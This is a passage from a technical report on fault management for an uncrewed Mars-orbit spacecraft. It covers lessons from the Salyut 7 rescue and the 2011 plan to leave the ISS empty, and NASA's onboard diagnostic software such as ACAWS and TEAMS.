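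The ship should be able to handle faults without help for at least several hours, even when Earth is in contact. If *w* is the wait for a link, *d* the one-way communication delay and *h* the time people need to decide what to do, a command reaches the ship after *w* + 2*d* + *h*. If a fault occurs just as the ship goes behind Mars, when the planet is near its farthest from Earth, the wait is 60 minutes and the one-way delay about 22. If controllers take 15 minutes to decide, their command arrives after 119 minutes, one minute before the ship goes behind Mars again. If they take 20 minutes, the command arrives while the ship is out of contact, and the ship cannot receive a command until three hours after the fault.

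The third requirement depends on having astronauts nearby. Without them, a fault at the start of a three-week silence would have to take at least three weeks to become critical, or software would have to handle it alone. Gateway's designers faced this harder problem because the 21 days of silence applied when no crew was present. The longest silence expected at Mars is also 21 days, but near the Moon only a broken link or a deliberate rehearsal would have caused one that long.

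According to Badger and colleagues, expected gaps in relay coverage in Earth orbit typically last less than ten minutes, so controllers can deal with most faults that take an hour to become serious. A station such as Haven-1 could therefore be left empty with much less autonomy than a ship at Mars, provided that somebody on the ground was watching it.

### What would have to change

The table compares current values, based mainly on the ISS, with the values Badger and colleagues want for the Mars ship. Each cell gives the current value first.

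| Function | Between commands | Between unplanned interventions | Between telemetry | Time to criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | months → months to years | months → months to years | seconds to minutes → hours to days | milliseconds → hours to years |
| Attitude control | hours to days → months | months to years → years | minutes to hours → hours to days | seconds to minutes → hours |
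| Attitude thrusters | hours to days → days | hours to days → days | hours to days → days | seconds → hours |
| Cabin pressure | minutes → weeks to months | days to weeks → weeks to months | seconds to minutes → weeks to months | minutes to hours → hours |
| Water | hours → weeks to months | days → weeks to months | minutes → months | minutes to weeks → hours to months |

Power distribution already runs for months without a command, but controllers watch it almost continuously, and some of its faults do harm in milliseconds. Attitude control has a similar problem, since an unexpected spin can soon turn the solar arrays away from the Sun and the antennas away from Earth.

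With nobody aboard, the time between commands to the life-support pressure system grows from minutes to weeks, partly because the oxygen supply is off and nobody is breathing the air. The ranges for water are wide because they cover different faults. A leak can damage other equipment within minutes on today's station, while a decline in water quality can take weeks to matter.

The propulsion values do not fully meet the first requirement, because the thrusters would still need a command every few days and Earth might be out of contact for three weeks. Either the surface crew would have to send those commands, which is more than emergency help, or the software would have to run the thrusters without commands for longer than the table specifies. Telemetry has a similar problem, since an interval of hours to days is enough for the hourly blackouts, but during conjunction the monitoring has to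 happen on the ship or on Mars.

All of these values are rough. The specialists chose the desired values by considering the mission's needs, the controllers' workload and what technology might achieve, and a range such as "hours to years" covers many different faults. The table shows where the large gaps are, but it is too rough to use for designing a power system.

### From milliseconds to hours

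A short circuit in one piece of equipment draws so much current that it can deprive everything else on the same supply line, or bus, of power. No person on Earth or aboard could react in time, so an automatic switch has to cut off the faulty equipment. By isolating the fault this way, software can extend the time the rest of the ship can go without human help from milliseconds to hours.

Suppose the fault has also cut one bus off from its solar array, leaving it to run on a battery. The battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours and the equipment on the bus draws 5 kilowatts, so the power will last two hours. These numbers are invented, but Badger and colleagues propose the next two steps.

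1. The software switches off less important equipment (load shedding). If that reduces the demand from 5 kilowatts to 2, the same battery lasts for five hours.
2. The software connects the bus to another one that still has a working source. If the second bus can spare 2 kilowatts, the battery stops draining and there is no longer an immediate deadline.

The ship now has less in reserve, and another failure could be serious. But controllers can examine the fault when contact returns, instead of having to respond before the battery runs down.

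Both steps can go wrong. Turning off the heater on a propellant line saves power, but the cold line may become a problem within minutes or hours. Connecting two buses before the software has isolated the short circuit could leave both without enough power. The software needs information on what each piece of equipment does for the others, as well as how much power it uses. Badger and colleagues describe today's automatic load shedding as safe but not always the best choice, and want software that can find a better one for the situation.

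Detecting electrical faults earlier would also help. A loose connection may spark for some time before it causes a short circuit, and small currents may leak where they should not. If the distribution system could detect these signs, it could isolate the equipment while the fault was still minor.

Simple design can provide some of the extra time. The ISS's main computers direct the motors that turn its solar arrays to follow the Sun. Engineers designed the motors to keep turning if they lose contact with those computers, without the fault having to be diagnosed first. The arrays gradually drift off target but still produce power, so the station does not have to fall back on its batteries at once.

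### Going to sleep and waking up

The quiet months in the middle of dormancy are easier to automate than the beginning and the end. According to Badger and colleagues, people now send commands to the computer hardware weeks apart to keep it in a steady state, but minutes apart when they are changing that state. During a change, they also need telemetry every few seconds instead of every few minutes.

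A spacecraft entering dormancy must shut down its life support in the right order. Life support must keep the cabin habitable until the last astronaut has left, so nobody can finish the shutdown from inside. Before leaving, the crew uses up some of the stored water, treats the recycling equipment and changes the filters. Afterward, the oxygen supply goes off and the cabin starts to cool. The equipment that removes moisture has to keep running while the cabin cools, perhaps for several days, because water would otherwise condense on the cold walls. Software that turned off all of life support at once could leave the electronics in a wet cabin.

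Reactivating the spacecraft is harder, because almost every system has to work again before anyone is there to help. The computers and sensors for docking must start first. The batteries need a full charge, and the solar arrays must turn so that they produce more power for the extra equipment. Life support then has to restore pressure and oxygen, warm the cabin, and remove the vapours that plastics and other materials have given off during the months with nobody aboard. The air may also be too dry for people, and the design Badger and colleagues considered had no humidifier.

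Some of this equipment is dangerous to start unattended. The oxygen generator has hazards that could destroy the habitat, and Badger and colleagues advise against starting it unless telemetry and remote commands are working. The ship's software might be able to carry out every step of reactivating the ship during conjunction, but it would be safer to wait for a link to Earth or to the surface crew.

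The crew cannot wait indefinitely, however. Earth and Mars have to be in the right positions for the flight home, and missing the departure date could mean a delay of months or years. If the ship cannot confirm that its cabin is habitable, the astronauts may have to enter in spacesuits and finish the job by hand. In some cases this would let them survive even if the ship fails to reactivate properly, but they would have to do the repairs just after flying up from the surface.

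The vehicle system manager, which coordinates the subsystems, would carry out much of the transition to uncrewed operation and much of the transition back. While nobody is aboard between the transitions, most subsystems can largely control themselves. During a transition, however, each change affects several others, and an unexpected result at one step may require reordering the remaining steps.

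### Faults that matter less without a crew

Some emergencies become less urgent when nobody is aboard. A build-up of carbon dioxide can kill people but does little to most equipment, so the spacecraft doesn't need to correct it until shortly before the crew returns. The same is true of contaminated drinking water and a failed oxygen supply. False fire alarms should also become rarer, because their usual cause on the ISS is dust stirred up by astronauts.

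With nobody aboard, a loss of cabin pressure is less urgent but still matters. The time available to respond depends on how long the electronics can work as the air thins and how much gas the ship can spare. Badger and colleagues ask for hours to respond to leaks, fires and toxic air, compared with seconds on the station.

Faults in power, cooling, attitude control and propulsion are as serious in an empty ship as in an occupied one. A propellant leak can leave the crew unable to get home, whether or not anyone is aboard when it starts. Faults may also be harder to fix in an empty ship, because repairs often need a crew. When a computer on the ISS fails, controllers first collect its records and turn it off and on again. If that does not work, they ask an astronaut to replace it. An empty ship needs a spare already connected, a robot that can swap the computer, or enough other working equipment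 to manage until the crew returns.

When nobody is aboard, a ship's software can switch off far more than it could with a crew. A robotic probe that meets a problem it cannot solve can enter a "safe mode", in which it stays warm, keeps its batteries charged and listens for commands. A crewed ship must also keep lighting and life support on, even in an emergency, and life support uses much of the power and produces much of the heat.

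How dormant the ship should be depends on how soon the crew might need it. Badger and colleagues note that astronauts on the surface may rely on it as a refuge if something goes wrong there. In that case, the ship may have to hold more oxygen than an ordinary dormant craft, despite the greater risk of fire, and keep life support ready to restart quickly. A broken oxygen supply on the ship may be harmless for most of a 500-day stay, but it becomes urgent if the surface habitat fails.

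## What happened when space stations were left empty

Badger and colleagues' Mars ship is only a design, but crews have left real space stations empty many times. In most cases, controllers on the ground kept the station working until the next crew arrived. The main exception was the Soviet station Salyut 7, which lost power and contact in 1985 and froze. In 2011, NASA and its partners came within a week of leaving the ISS empty, after planning in detail how they would run it from the ground.

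### Nine gaps between crews

The table lists periods when four stations were empty. It leaves out other such periods on Mir and Salyut 6. The Salyut 7 dates come from NASA's *Mir Hardware Heritage*, a history of Soviet and Russian spacecraft.

| Station and control centre | Empty | Days | What the next crew had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylab (Houston) | June–July 1973 | 36 | Fit new gyroscopes |
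| Skylab | September–November 1973 | 52 | Refill a leaking coolant loop |
| Salyut 7 (near Moscow) | December 1982–June 1983 | 200 | Unload a cargo craft that had docked in the gap |
| Salyut 7 | November 1983–February 1984 | 78 | Reactivate a dark station, which took eight days |
| Salyut 7 | October 1984–June 1985 | 249 | Revive a frozen station with no power |
| Salyut 7 | November 1985–May 1986 | 166 | Finish experiments that an earlier crew had abandoned |
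| Mir (near Moscow) | August 1999–April 2000 | 222 | Reactivate the station and look for an air leak |
| Tiangong (Beijing) | September–October 2021 | 30 | Unload a cargo ship that had docked in the gap |
| Tiangong | April–June 2022 | 50 | Unload another cargo ship |

Skylab, the first American station, was in most danger before anyone had boarded it. During its launch in May 1973, it lost one of its two main solar wings and a shield meant to keep out the Sun's heat, and debris jammed the other wing. The station overheated when controllers in Houston turned it to face the Sun and ran short of power when they turned it away. They spent 11 days adjusting its angle to limit both problems, until three astronauts arrived with a sunshade. The crew later freed the jammed wing.

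Mir's crew left in August 1999, when Russia was short of money to run the station. Air leaked slowly from the cabin over the following months. An uncrewed cargo ship docked with supplies in February 2000, and two cosmonauts followed in April. Cargo ships docked automatically with China's Tiangong station both times it was empty, and China reported no serious failure.

Apart from short visits by shuttle astronauts, the ISS was empty until late 2000, and it has not been empty for long since. William Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, told the U.S. House of Representatives in written testimony in October 2011 that NASA had prepared the station for short uncrewed periods 22 times. Each time, either both members of a two-person crew went on a spacewalk or a crew moved its Soyuz capsule from one docking port to another. These periods are weak evidence about long gaps because the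 crew was only hours from going back inside.

### How Salyut 7 froze

Three cosmonauts left Salyut 7 on 2 October 1984. The station had already been empty twice between crews without serious trouble, but in February 1985 it abruptly stopped communicating with mission control. On 2 March the newspaper *Pravda* announced that the station had completed its work and was flying on in automatic mode. By the end of March the Soviet authorities had decided to try to rescue it.

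The cosmonauts who boarded the station in June worked out what had happened. A sensor had failed in the system that pointed the solar arrays at the Sun, which kept the batteries from recharging. A fault in the telemetry radio kept controllers from seeing the batteries run down. The batteries soon went flat, and every system on the station shut down.

Either fault alone would probably have been manageable. With good telemetry, controllers could have tried to turn the arrays back towards the Sun. Charged batteries could have kept the station warm while engineers worked on the radio. The time to criticality was however long the batteries lasted, and the controllers did not know that they were already draining.

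Soviet capsules usually docked automatically, but according to Astronomy's *The forgotten rescue of the Salyut 7 space station*, this required the computers on both craft to stay in constant communication. The rescue crew would have to dock with the disabled station by hand, and a botched attempt could have crippled their capsule. Vladimir Dzhanibekov got the command partly because he had docked by hand with Salyut 7 before, when it was working. According to Russkiy Mir, he and the flight engineer, Viktor Savinykh, practised thousands of scenarios in a docking simulator. Savinykh also learned to find his way around the station's compartments by touch.

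They launched on 6 June and arrived two days later. The station was rolling slowly about its long axis with its solar arrays pointing in random directions. The cosmonauts measured their distance with a handheld laser range finder and flew around the station to look for damage before they docked. No Soyuz had docked with an inactive station before. They confirmed through electrical connectors in the docking collar that the station had no power. The two men sampled the air before opening the hatch and found it breathable but very cold. Frost covered the walls and equipment, and they worked in winter clothes and fur-lined hats.

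All eight batteries were dead, and two were beyond recovery. The cosmonauts used the Soyuz to turn the whole station until sunlight fell on the arrays, and recharged the other six. They switched on the air heaters on 10 June and restored attitude control on 13 June, so a cargo ship could dock. It arrived on 23 June with three new batteries, propellant and other replacement parts. The crew kept the wall heaters off until the frost had evaporated, to keep meltwater out of the equipment. The water tanks took until the end of June to thaw, and the humidity didn't return to normal until the end of July. Freezing had broken the water heater, so the crew warmed their fluids with a powerful television light.

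People got aboard about four months after contact was lost. This was possible because the station was in Earth orbit, a trained commander was available and the roll was slow enough to match by hand. A ship in Mars orbit could count on the last two conditions only if its crew was nearby on the surface, with a working craft to reach it.

Salyut 7 had serious faults even with people aboard. An oxidizer line in its propulsion system burst in September 1983 while two cosmonauts were living there. The next crew made five spacewalks to bypass and seal the damaged section, but the station never used its main engines to raise its orbit again. The damage did not spread, because controllers knew about the burst line and visiting cargo ships could raise the orbit instead.

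### The plan to leave the ISS empty in 2011

The 2011 ISS crisis began on 24 August, when a Russian Soyuz rocket failed on the way to orbit and destroyed the Progress cargo ship it was carrying. Crews flew on a very similar rocket, and NASA had retired the space shuttle a month earlier, so nobody could travel to the station until Russian engineers had explained the failure. The astronauts already aboard had plenty of supplies, but their Soyuz capsules were certified for only 200 days in space because their thruster propellant degrades. Three of the six went home in September, and the other three had to leave by 22 November.

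Bach, Brand and Hasbrook, in *Requirements, Resource Planning and Management for Decrewing/Recrewing Scenarios*, describe how ten groups of specialists prepared for gaps ranging from a few days to more than a year. The planners worked to six priorities, in this order:

1. Keep the station safe, and keep the ground able to see its condition, until a crew returned.
2. Give critical systems as much backup as possible.
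3. Prevent the loss of critical hardware.
4. Prevent the loss of scientific results.
5. Leave the station arranged so that the next crew could restart normal work quickly.
6. Continue research, including during the empty period.

The second priority changed how the astronauts spent their time. They would normally postpone a repair if a backup was working, partly because they could act at once if the backup failed too. Nobody would be aboard an empty station to do that, so jobs such as replacing a smoke detector were given higher priority. The commander, Mike Fossum, installed a cable that gave equipment a second source of power. The cabin had two water cooling loops, and the crew were also to connect equipment that depended on one loop to the other.

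Harding's *ISS managers prepare for possible de-crew* lists more of the arrangements, drawn from internal NASA presentations. The crew would close every hatch so that a puncture in one module would not empty the others. They would throw out batteries and any rubbish that could grow mould, and switch off laptops and the equipment that makes oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. The dehumidifier would stay on to prevent condensation, as would the fans that move air between modules, although moving air can feed a fire and nobody would be there to put one out. The water recycling equipment would run from time to time so that fluid did not stagnate in the pipes. On Badger and colleagues' Mars ship, this equipment would be flushed and stopped, which makes sense for a planned absence of 500 days but less so for one that might end within a week.

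Some preparations were for the next crew. They would bring air-quality monitors, masks and goggles in case ground controllers could not tell what the air inside was like, and a memory stick with the reactivation procedures in case the onboard network was down. The departing astronauts recorded handover videos for their successors to watch on Earth.

Controllers in Houston and Moscow could do much of the work of running the empty station, but not all of it.

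| Task | Possible from the ground? |
|---|---|
| Raise the orbit or avoid debris | Yes |
| Dock a cargo ship | Yes, but with no manual backup |
| Take propellant from a cargo ship | Yes |
| Take air from a cargo ship | No |
| Seal off a punctured module | Yes, by closing the valves between modules |
| Command the American segment after losing its three main computers | Only in part |
| Replace most failed equipment | No |
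| Clean up a coolant leak | No |

Docking was the least reliable of the tasks marked "yes". The crew would remove the clamps that helped hold Progress ships in place, so that one ship could leave and another could dock after the crew had gone. But the automatic docking system had failed many times, and astronauts normally stood ready to steer the ship in by remote control. If the system failed with nobody aboard, a second fault could have led to a collision like the one that damaged Mir in 1997.

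If all three main computers failed, as they had once before, another computer would take over, but it could not receive commands over the usual radio link. Controllers would have had to send limited commands through the Russian segment while the station passed over Russian ground stations.

None of this was needed in the end, because a Progress launch succeeded at the end of October and three new crew members docked on 16 November, six days before the old crew left. The planners had left any task that would later have to be undone until the final week, so the astronauts had relatively little to reverse.

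### How long the air would last

The station slowly leaks air. Bach and colleagues report that planners wanted the crew to raise the cabin pressure to 14.8 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above normal sea-level pressure, just before leaving. The pressure would then fall to 14.0 psi before the station was refilled from its own tanks. The tanks held about 390 pounds of usable nitrogen and 663 pounds of oxygen.

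The size of each refill can be calculated from the ideal gas law. If the pressure drops by Δ*P* in a volume *V* at temperature *T*, the amount of gas lost is Δ*P* × *V* / (*R* × *T*) moles, where *R* is the gas constant. The drop is 0.8 psi, or 5,516 pascals, and the planned volume of the completed station was 33,125 cubic feet, or 938 cubic metres. At 22°C this gives about 2,110 moles, or 134 pounds of air.

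Air on the station is about 80% nitrogen and 20% oxygen, so each refill would take about 104 pounds of nitrogen and 30 of oxygen. The reserve would hold enough nitrogen for 3.7 refills and enough oxygen for 22, which agrees with the planners' finding that nitrogen would run out first. If controllers added only nitrogen, each refill would take 130 pounds and the reserve would be enough for three.

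How long the nitrogen lasts depends on the leak rate, which Bach and colleagues don't give. Counting the air the crew would add before leaving, the station could lose about 635 pounds of gas before its pressure fell below 14.0 psi for good. That would take at least a year if the station leaked no more than about 1.7 pounds a day, though the limit is somewhat lower because the tanks leak too. Controllers would have had more time after that, because 14.0 psi is an operating limit and equipment fails only at a lower pressure. But they could not have topped up the cabin from a new cargo ship, because releasing its air required a crew.

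### What the ground did and what the software did

Controllers made the important decisions during most of these gaps. On Skylab, they chose the angle that balanced heat against power, and the onboard systems held it. The 2011 plan for the ISS divided the work in the same way, so the station would need automation but have little autonomy from the ground. Software would keep it pointed correctly, switch to backup computers and guide cargo ships in, while teams in Houston and Moscow decided what to do about anything unusual. Gerstenmaier compared this to the way controllers operate a robotic spacecraft.

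The automatic dockings at Tiangong and Salyut 7 were the most impressive automation on the empty stations. But a docking takes hours at most, and controllers can choose a time when they have good contact, so it is much easier to automate than looking after a whole station for three weeks without help.

Only Salyut 7, in 1985, was out of contact for months. It is a poor test of whether a station can operate on its own, because its batteries ran down and the radio lost power. Engineers would learn more if controllers deliberately sent no commands to a working station for several weeks, but they did not do this in any of the nine uncrewed periods. The rehearsals NASA planned for Gateway will no longer take place.

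The stations also differ too much to count as repeated trials of one design. Salyut 7 weighed about 20 tonnes and was built around 1980, while the ISS weighs about 400 tonnes and has two separate sets of critical systems, one American and one Russian. A modern craft would be unlikely to fail through the same pair of faults as Salyut 7, but it could still fail through another pair that nobody had thought to guard against.

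### The chance of losing an empty ISS

*NASA assessing procedures to leave space station vacant* (Clark, 2011) quotes the station's programme manager, Michael Suffredini, as saying in August 2011 that controllers could keep the station in orbit "indefinitely" as long as its systems kept operating. He also said that NASA was more likely to lose the station if it was unmanned, and that the increase in risk was "not insignificant". This second statement allows for the possibility that something important will break.

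Joseph Dyer, who chaired NASA's safety advisory panel, gave the U.S. House of Representatives an example of how the station might be lost. If cooling failed on both the American and Russian sides, the gyroscopes that hold the station's attitude could also fail, and it might begin to tumble. According to Harding, the antennas could then no longer stay pointed at satellites or ground stations, cargo ships could not dock, and nothing could raise the orbit. Dyer thought there might be ways to recover from this, but NASA assumed in its planning that losing attitude control would be catastrophic.

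It would take several failures to get that far, and a crew can repair the first before the second occurs. In 2010, astronauts replaced a failed pump that served half of the station's external cooling. An empty station would have had to rely on the other half until a crew or a suitable robot could replace the pump.

Dyer estimated that an out-of-control ISS would take about a year to re-enter the atmosphere from its orbit at the time. NASA planned to raise the orbit at the first sign that critical systems were losing their backups, which would extend this to between 18 and 24 months. The Soviet rescue of 1985 took only four months, but a tumbling ISS would be far harder to dock with than Salyut 7, and in 2011 the rockets that would have carried the rescuers were grounded. An uncontrolled re-entry would also endanger people on Earth. NASA (2024) warns that it would scatter very large pieces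 of debris over a wide area. Pieces of Skylab fell on Australia in 1979, and pieces of Salyut 7 fell on Argentina in 1991.

In 2011, Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, citing the newspaper *Florida Today*, reported a 10% chance of losing the station within six months without a crew and a 50% chance within a year. IBTimes' *What Are the Risks if International Space Station is Left Unmanned?* gave the same odds the same year. Both attribute the figures to earlier NASA risk assessments but don't identify a document, so the figures' reliability depends on the newspaper's account. At the House hearing, Dyer confirmed that NASA's risk model treated the crew as an important safeguard, but he gave no odds.

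The reported chances of losing the station, 10% in six months and 50% in a year, are at least consistent with how it was expected to fail. If the danger were the same every month, a 10% chance in six months would become only 19% in a year. But the danger grows when nobody can make repairs, because failed units stay failed. Over twice the time, each unit is roughly twice as likely to have failed, so both units in a given pair are about four times as likely to have failed, and all three in a set of three about eight times. If there were many pairs whose failure could destroy the station, 10% in six months would become about 34% in a year. With sets of three it would become about 57%, so the reported 50% lies between the two.

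The nine gaps in the table cannot settle whether odds like these are realistic. No station was lost for good during them, although Salyut 7 would have been without the rescue. The gaps add up to about three years, but most were short and none lasted a year. If the danger grows over time as the two reported figures imply, a station with those odds would still have about an even chance of surviving all nine.

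## Detecting and diagnosing faults on board

Software aboard Salyut 7 could have read the falling battery voltage even with the telemetry radio broken. But to save the station, it would also have had to work out that the solar arrays were pointing the wrong way and turn them back. Onboard fault management has to check the readings, detect a departure from normal, find the cause, work out the effects and choose a response. NASA built most of these steps into software called the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), which it first tested in 2011.

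### Checking the readings

A reading can be wrong when the equipment is fine, so the software has to check its data first. ACAWS rejects physically improbable values, such as a temperature of 30 kelvin (−243°C), and values that have stopped updating for an unusually long time, according to Frank and Aaseng in *Transitioning Autonomous Systems Technology Research to a Flight Software Environment*. Most sensors jitter slightly, so a reading that stays exactly the same for many cycles is suspect. Aaseng, Frank and colleagues explain in *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System* that a rejected reading is still useful evidence, because it may mean that the sensor or the electronics that pass on its signal have failed.

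ACAWS then turns the good data into test results of "pass", "fail" or "unknown". The result is "unknown" if the test depends on a rejected reading. A pressure test on a pump that someone has switched off also gives "unknown", because the software would otherwise report a healthy pump as broken.

Engineers can also have the software report a fault only after several failed tests in a row. Suppose it tests 2,500 measurements once a second, or 216 million times a day, and random noise makes one test in 1,000 fail. Reporting every failure would produce 216,000 false reports a day. Requiring three in a row reduces that to about one every five days, if the errors are independent. The requirement delays reports by two seconds, and a loose connector can still cause a false report because its bad readings can last much longer.

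A sensor that slowly drifts passes all these checks, because its readings are plausible and still jitter. With two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With a third, it can identify the faulty sensor if only one has drifted.

### Four ways to detect a departure from normal

The simplest method is a limit check, which compares one reading with a fixed threshold. Rules combine several readings, as in "if the pump is on and the flow is low, report a pump fault". Mission control has used a rule-based program called CRANS for the ISS. *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, by Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, reports that CRANS's rules were hard to keep up to date because the station kept changing. Writing a rule for every situation is also impractical, because even 20 components, each either working or failed, have more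 than a million possible combinations.

A physics-based model calculates what the sensors should read. If equipment gives off *P* watts of heat into water flowing at *m* kilograms a second, the water warms by *P*/(*mc*) degrees, where *c* is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree. At 50 kilograms an hour, the flow used for the experiment rack on the ISS, 500 watts should warm the water by 8.6°C. If the sensors show a rise of 14°C, the real flow may be only about 31 kilograms an hour, the equipment may be producing more heat than expected, or a sensor may have drifted. A limit check would miss the fault if each reading were within its own limits.

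HyDE, a diagnostic program that NASA has used alongside ACAWS, models how equipment changes operating modes and how its temperatures and pressures behave. It first predicts the readings expected if nothing has failed. When the actual readings differ, it searches for one or more faults that would explain the difference. Frank considers this more powerful than using only pass and fail results, but it needs more computing. Such programs can have difficulty with mode changes. Livingstone, an early one that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, generally had to wait for equipment to settle after a command before it could make a diagnosis.

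A learned anomaly detector uses recorded data instead of equations. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) groups similar readings from normal operation into "boxes", each with a minimum and maximum for every measurement. It then calculates how far each new set of readings is from the nearest box. Suppose the cooling water normally warms by 4 to 5°C when the equipment uses 250 watts and by 8 to 9°C when it uses 500. A rise of 4.5°C at 500 watts is outside both boxes, although each number is normal by itself.

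| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check | A threshold for each measurement | Strange combinations of acceptable readings |
| Rules | Experts to write and update them | Situations for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Physics-based model | Equations, accurate values and more computing power | Faults outside the model, or too small to stand out from its errors |
| Learned detector | Recordings covering all the normal conditions | Faults already present in the recordings |

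The learned detector is the only one of the four that might catch a fault nobody anticipated and no equation covers. But it indicates only that something is unusual. Operating the equipment in an unfamiliar but harmless way can also trigger it, so someone then has to find out whether there is a fault.

### From symptoms to a cause

ACAWS diagnoses faults with a commercial program called TEAMS. Engineers describe the components, how they are connected and how each can fail. From this description, TEAMS produces a matrix that links each fault to the tests that should fail when it occurs.

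The table is a small invented example for a cooling loop. A pump pushes coolant through a filter and past the equipment. A valve controls how much coolant goes through a radiator, which gets rid of the heat. The pressure sensor is on the coolant reservoir, so its reading does not depend on the pump.

| Fault | Enough flow | Enough pressure | Coolant not too cold | Equipment not too hot | Added test: pump turning |
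|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stopped | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Filter blocked | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Small leak | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Valve stuck open to radiator | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Suppose the first four tests show low flow and hot equipment, with everything else normal. The normal pressure rules out a leak, and the normal coolant temperature rules out the valve. A stopped pump and a blocked filter both remain possible. They produce the same four results, so further analysis of those results cannot distinguish them. TEAMS would report them as an ambiguity group, a set of faults that explain the evidence equally well. A sensor that shows whether the pump is turning would distinguish them.

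Every extra sensor adds mass and data and can itself fail. If there is a crew, an astronaut can supply the missing observation instead. Colombano and colleagues describe a loop in which ACAWS recommends a troubleshooting procedure, an astronaut reports the result, and the software repeats the diagnosis until one cause is left or it has no more tests to suggest. On an empty spacecraft, a robot might make the observation, or the software might change the pump's speed and monitor the electric current it draws.

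This method can fail when symptoms develop slowly. When the pump stops, the flow falls at once, but the equipment may take several minutes to overheat. If the software counts a normal temperature during those minutes as a pass, it will rule out the pump, which is the real cause. The software must keep the result as "unknown" until the equipment has had time to warm up. Frank and Aaseng give a harder case, in which a coolant leak may never produce the expected rise in temperature because the surroundings are cold or the equipment is generating little heat.

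A failed sensor can also cause the software to make a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the flow sensor sticks at a low but valid-looking value while the loop works normally. At first the equipment temperature is "unknown", so the results fit a stopped pump or a blocked filter, and the software might shut down a healthy pump. After a few minutes the equipment is still cool, which fits neither fault. The engineers can prevent the mistake by listing "flow sensor failed" as a fifth fault. The software would then include the sensor among the possible causes from the start and, if there was time, could wait for the temperature before acting.

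### One fault, many alarms

Electrical faults spread particularly widely. In the power system that NASA used to test ACAWS, each distribution unit could supply eight pieces of equipment. If a unit fails and each of the eight raises three alarms, such as for lost power, lost data and a stopped fan, the crew gets 24 alarms from one fault. The fault may also cut off the data needed to diagnose it, because the unit's measurements pass through a small computer inside the unit.

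ACAWS deals with this by distinguishing failed components from affected ones. Colombano and colleagues compare a burned-out light bulb with one that is dark because of a power cut and will work again when the power returns. After TEAMS finds the fault, another program follows the connections outward from it and lists everything that has lost power, data or another resource. The crew can then see one cause and its effects instead of 24 apparently separate problems.

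The program also lists equipment that still works but has lost its backup. This helps identify the next worst failure, the additional fault that would do the most harm. Controllers spent part of the first hours of the 2013 cooling failure preparing for such a fault.

The spacecraft can sometimes respond before the software has identified the cause of a fault. A stopped pump and a blocked filter both deprive equipment of cooling, so moving the equipment to a second cooling loop makes sense in either case. Restarting the pump helps only if the pump is the problem. When TEAMS cannot narrow the possible faults down to one, ACAWS therefore lists the equipment lost under every remaining explanation separately from the equipment lost under only some of them.

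Frank and Aaseng could not tell whether a dead distribution unit had a failed computer or a failed internal power supply, but the distinction hardly matters if the remedy is to replace the whole unit. It matters more that they could not tell a real short circuit from a breaker that had tripped by mistake, because the test system measured current only once a second, too slowly to catch a short's brief surge. Closing the breaker again would fix a mistaken trip but could be dangerous if the short were real.

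The software also has to keep a fault on record after its symptoms disappear. For example, when a faulty device draws too much current, its breaker trips and the current falls to zero. ACAWS keeps reporting the fault until it has positive evidence that someone has cleared it.

### From a mock habitat to Orion

NASA first tried ACAWS on its Deep Space Habitat, a ground-based mock-up, in three tests in 2011 and 2012. The diagnostic model covered only part of the electrical system, and the test team planted the faults. In the last test, four people lived in the habitat for ten days. Colombano and colleagues report that ACAWS diagnosed failures in any of four power connections, and other software then guided the crew through the recovery or carried it out.

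The next version was much larger and could recognise about 3,500 failure modes on NASA's Orion capsule, from faulty sensors to the loss of major components. It monitored about 2,500 telemetry items and updated its diagnosis once a second on an ordinary laptop. NASA tested it on data from Orion's uncrewed first test flight in December 2014, from before launch until after landing. ACAWS ran on the ground and had no control over the capsule.

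The data showed a normally working spacecraft, so the ACAWS team added fault signatures with support from NASA's flight operations staff. Flight controllers who evaluated the system thought it would help them understand failures quickly and, with enough training, respond faster and more accurately.

This is useful evidence that the displays made sense to experienced people and that the method could handle most of a spacecraft at once. But Frank reports the controllers' opinion rather than measured response times or error rates. The fault data also came from the developers' own team, so the test could not show how often ACAWS would be right about a fault missing from its model. Orion's flight, at about four and a half hours, was also too short to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the software had raised none in that time, the true rate could have been as high as 16 a day, at the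 95% confidence level.

The number of possible combinations also makes diagnosis difficult. Twelve pass-or-fail tests can produce 4,096 patterns, enough in principle to distinguish 3,500 single faults, but in practice many faults affect the same tests. If two faults can occur together, there are about 6 million possible pairs.

### Moving the software to a flight computer

Spacecraft computers have much less processing power and memory than a laptop. According to Frank and Aaseng, spacecraft programmes had good reason to hesitate to use this kind of software, because nobody could tell them accurately how much processing power and memory it would need. Frank and Aaseng therefore rewrote parts of ACAWS in C and C++, which are common in flight software, and ran it on a PowerPC 750 processor with an operating system that had flown on many uncrewed missions. Some of the programs worked the first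 time they were loaded.

Aaseng and colleagues later ran fault detection and diagnosis on three flight computers at once, as part of a simulated empty habitat. The software monitored 208 measurements and could diagnose 159 faults. To test it, the team disconnected computers, corrupted messages and opened switches with hidden commands. It performed as intended in all eight scenarios. However, the program that works out a fault's effects still ran on a separate Linux machine.

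NASA then put the Orion version, whose model had grown to about 5,000 faults, on a flight computer. This was strong evidence that diagnosis for a whole spacecraft can fit on the hardware, but it added little evidence about whether the diagnoses would be right in flight.

Later work used the same approach for other spacecraft. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues (2023) tested a prototype manager for Gateway on engine burns that failed at different times and for different reasons. The prototype detected the problem in every scenario and made a new plan. NASA has also paid Qualtech Systems, which makes TEAMS, to extend TEAMS for HelioSwarm, a planned robotic mission to study the solar wind.

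NASA's diagnostic programs HyDE and IMS monitored a water quality analyser on the ISS for seven months in 2014 and 2015. HyDE could detect 70 faults from 22 measurements. Frank reports that the astronauts and the software together managed the analyser's activities successfully 88% of the time. That figure includes planning and the crew's own decisions, so it is not the accuracy of the diagnoses. The astronauts generally disregarded IMS, the learned detector, because its warnings did not call for any action, and NASA left it out of later demonstrations.

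### Missed faults and false alarms

A lower alarm threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. For a rare fault, most alarms may be false even if the detector is very good.

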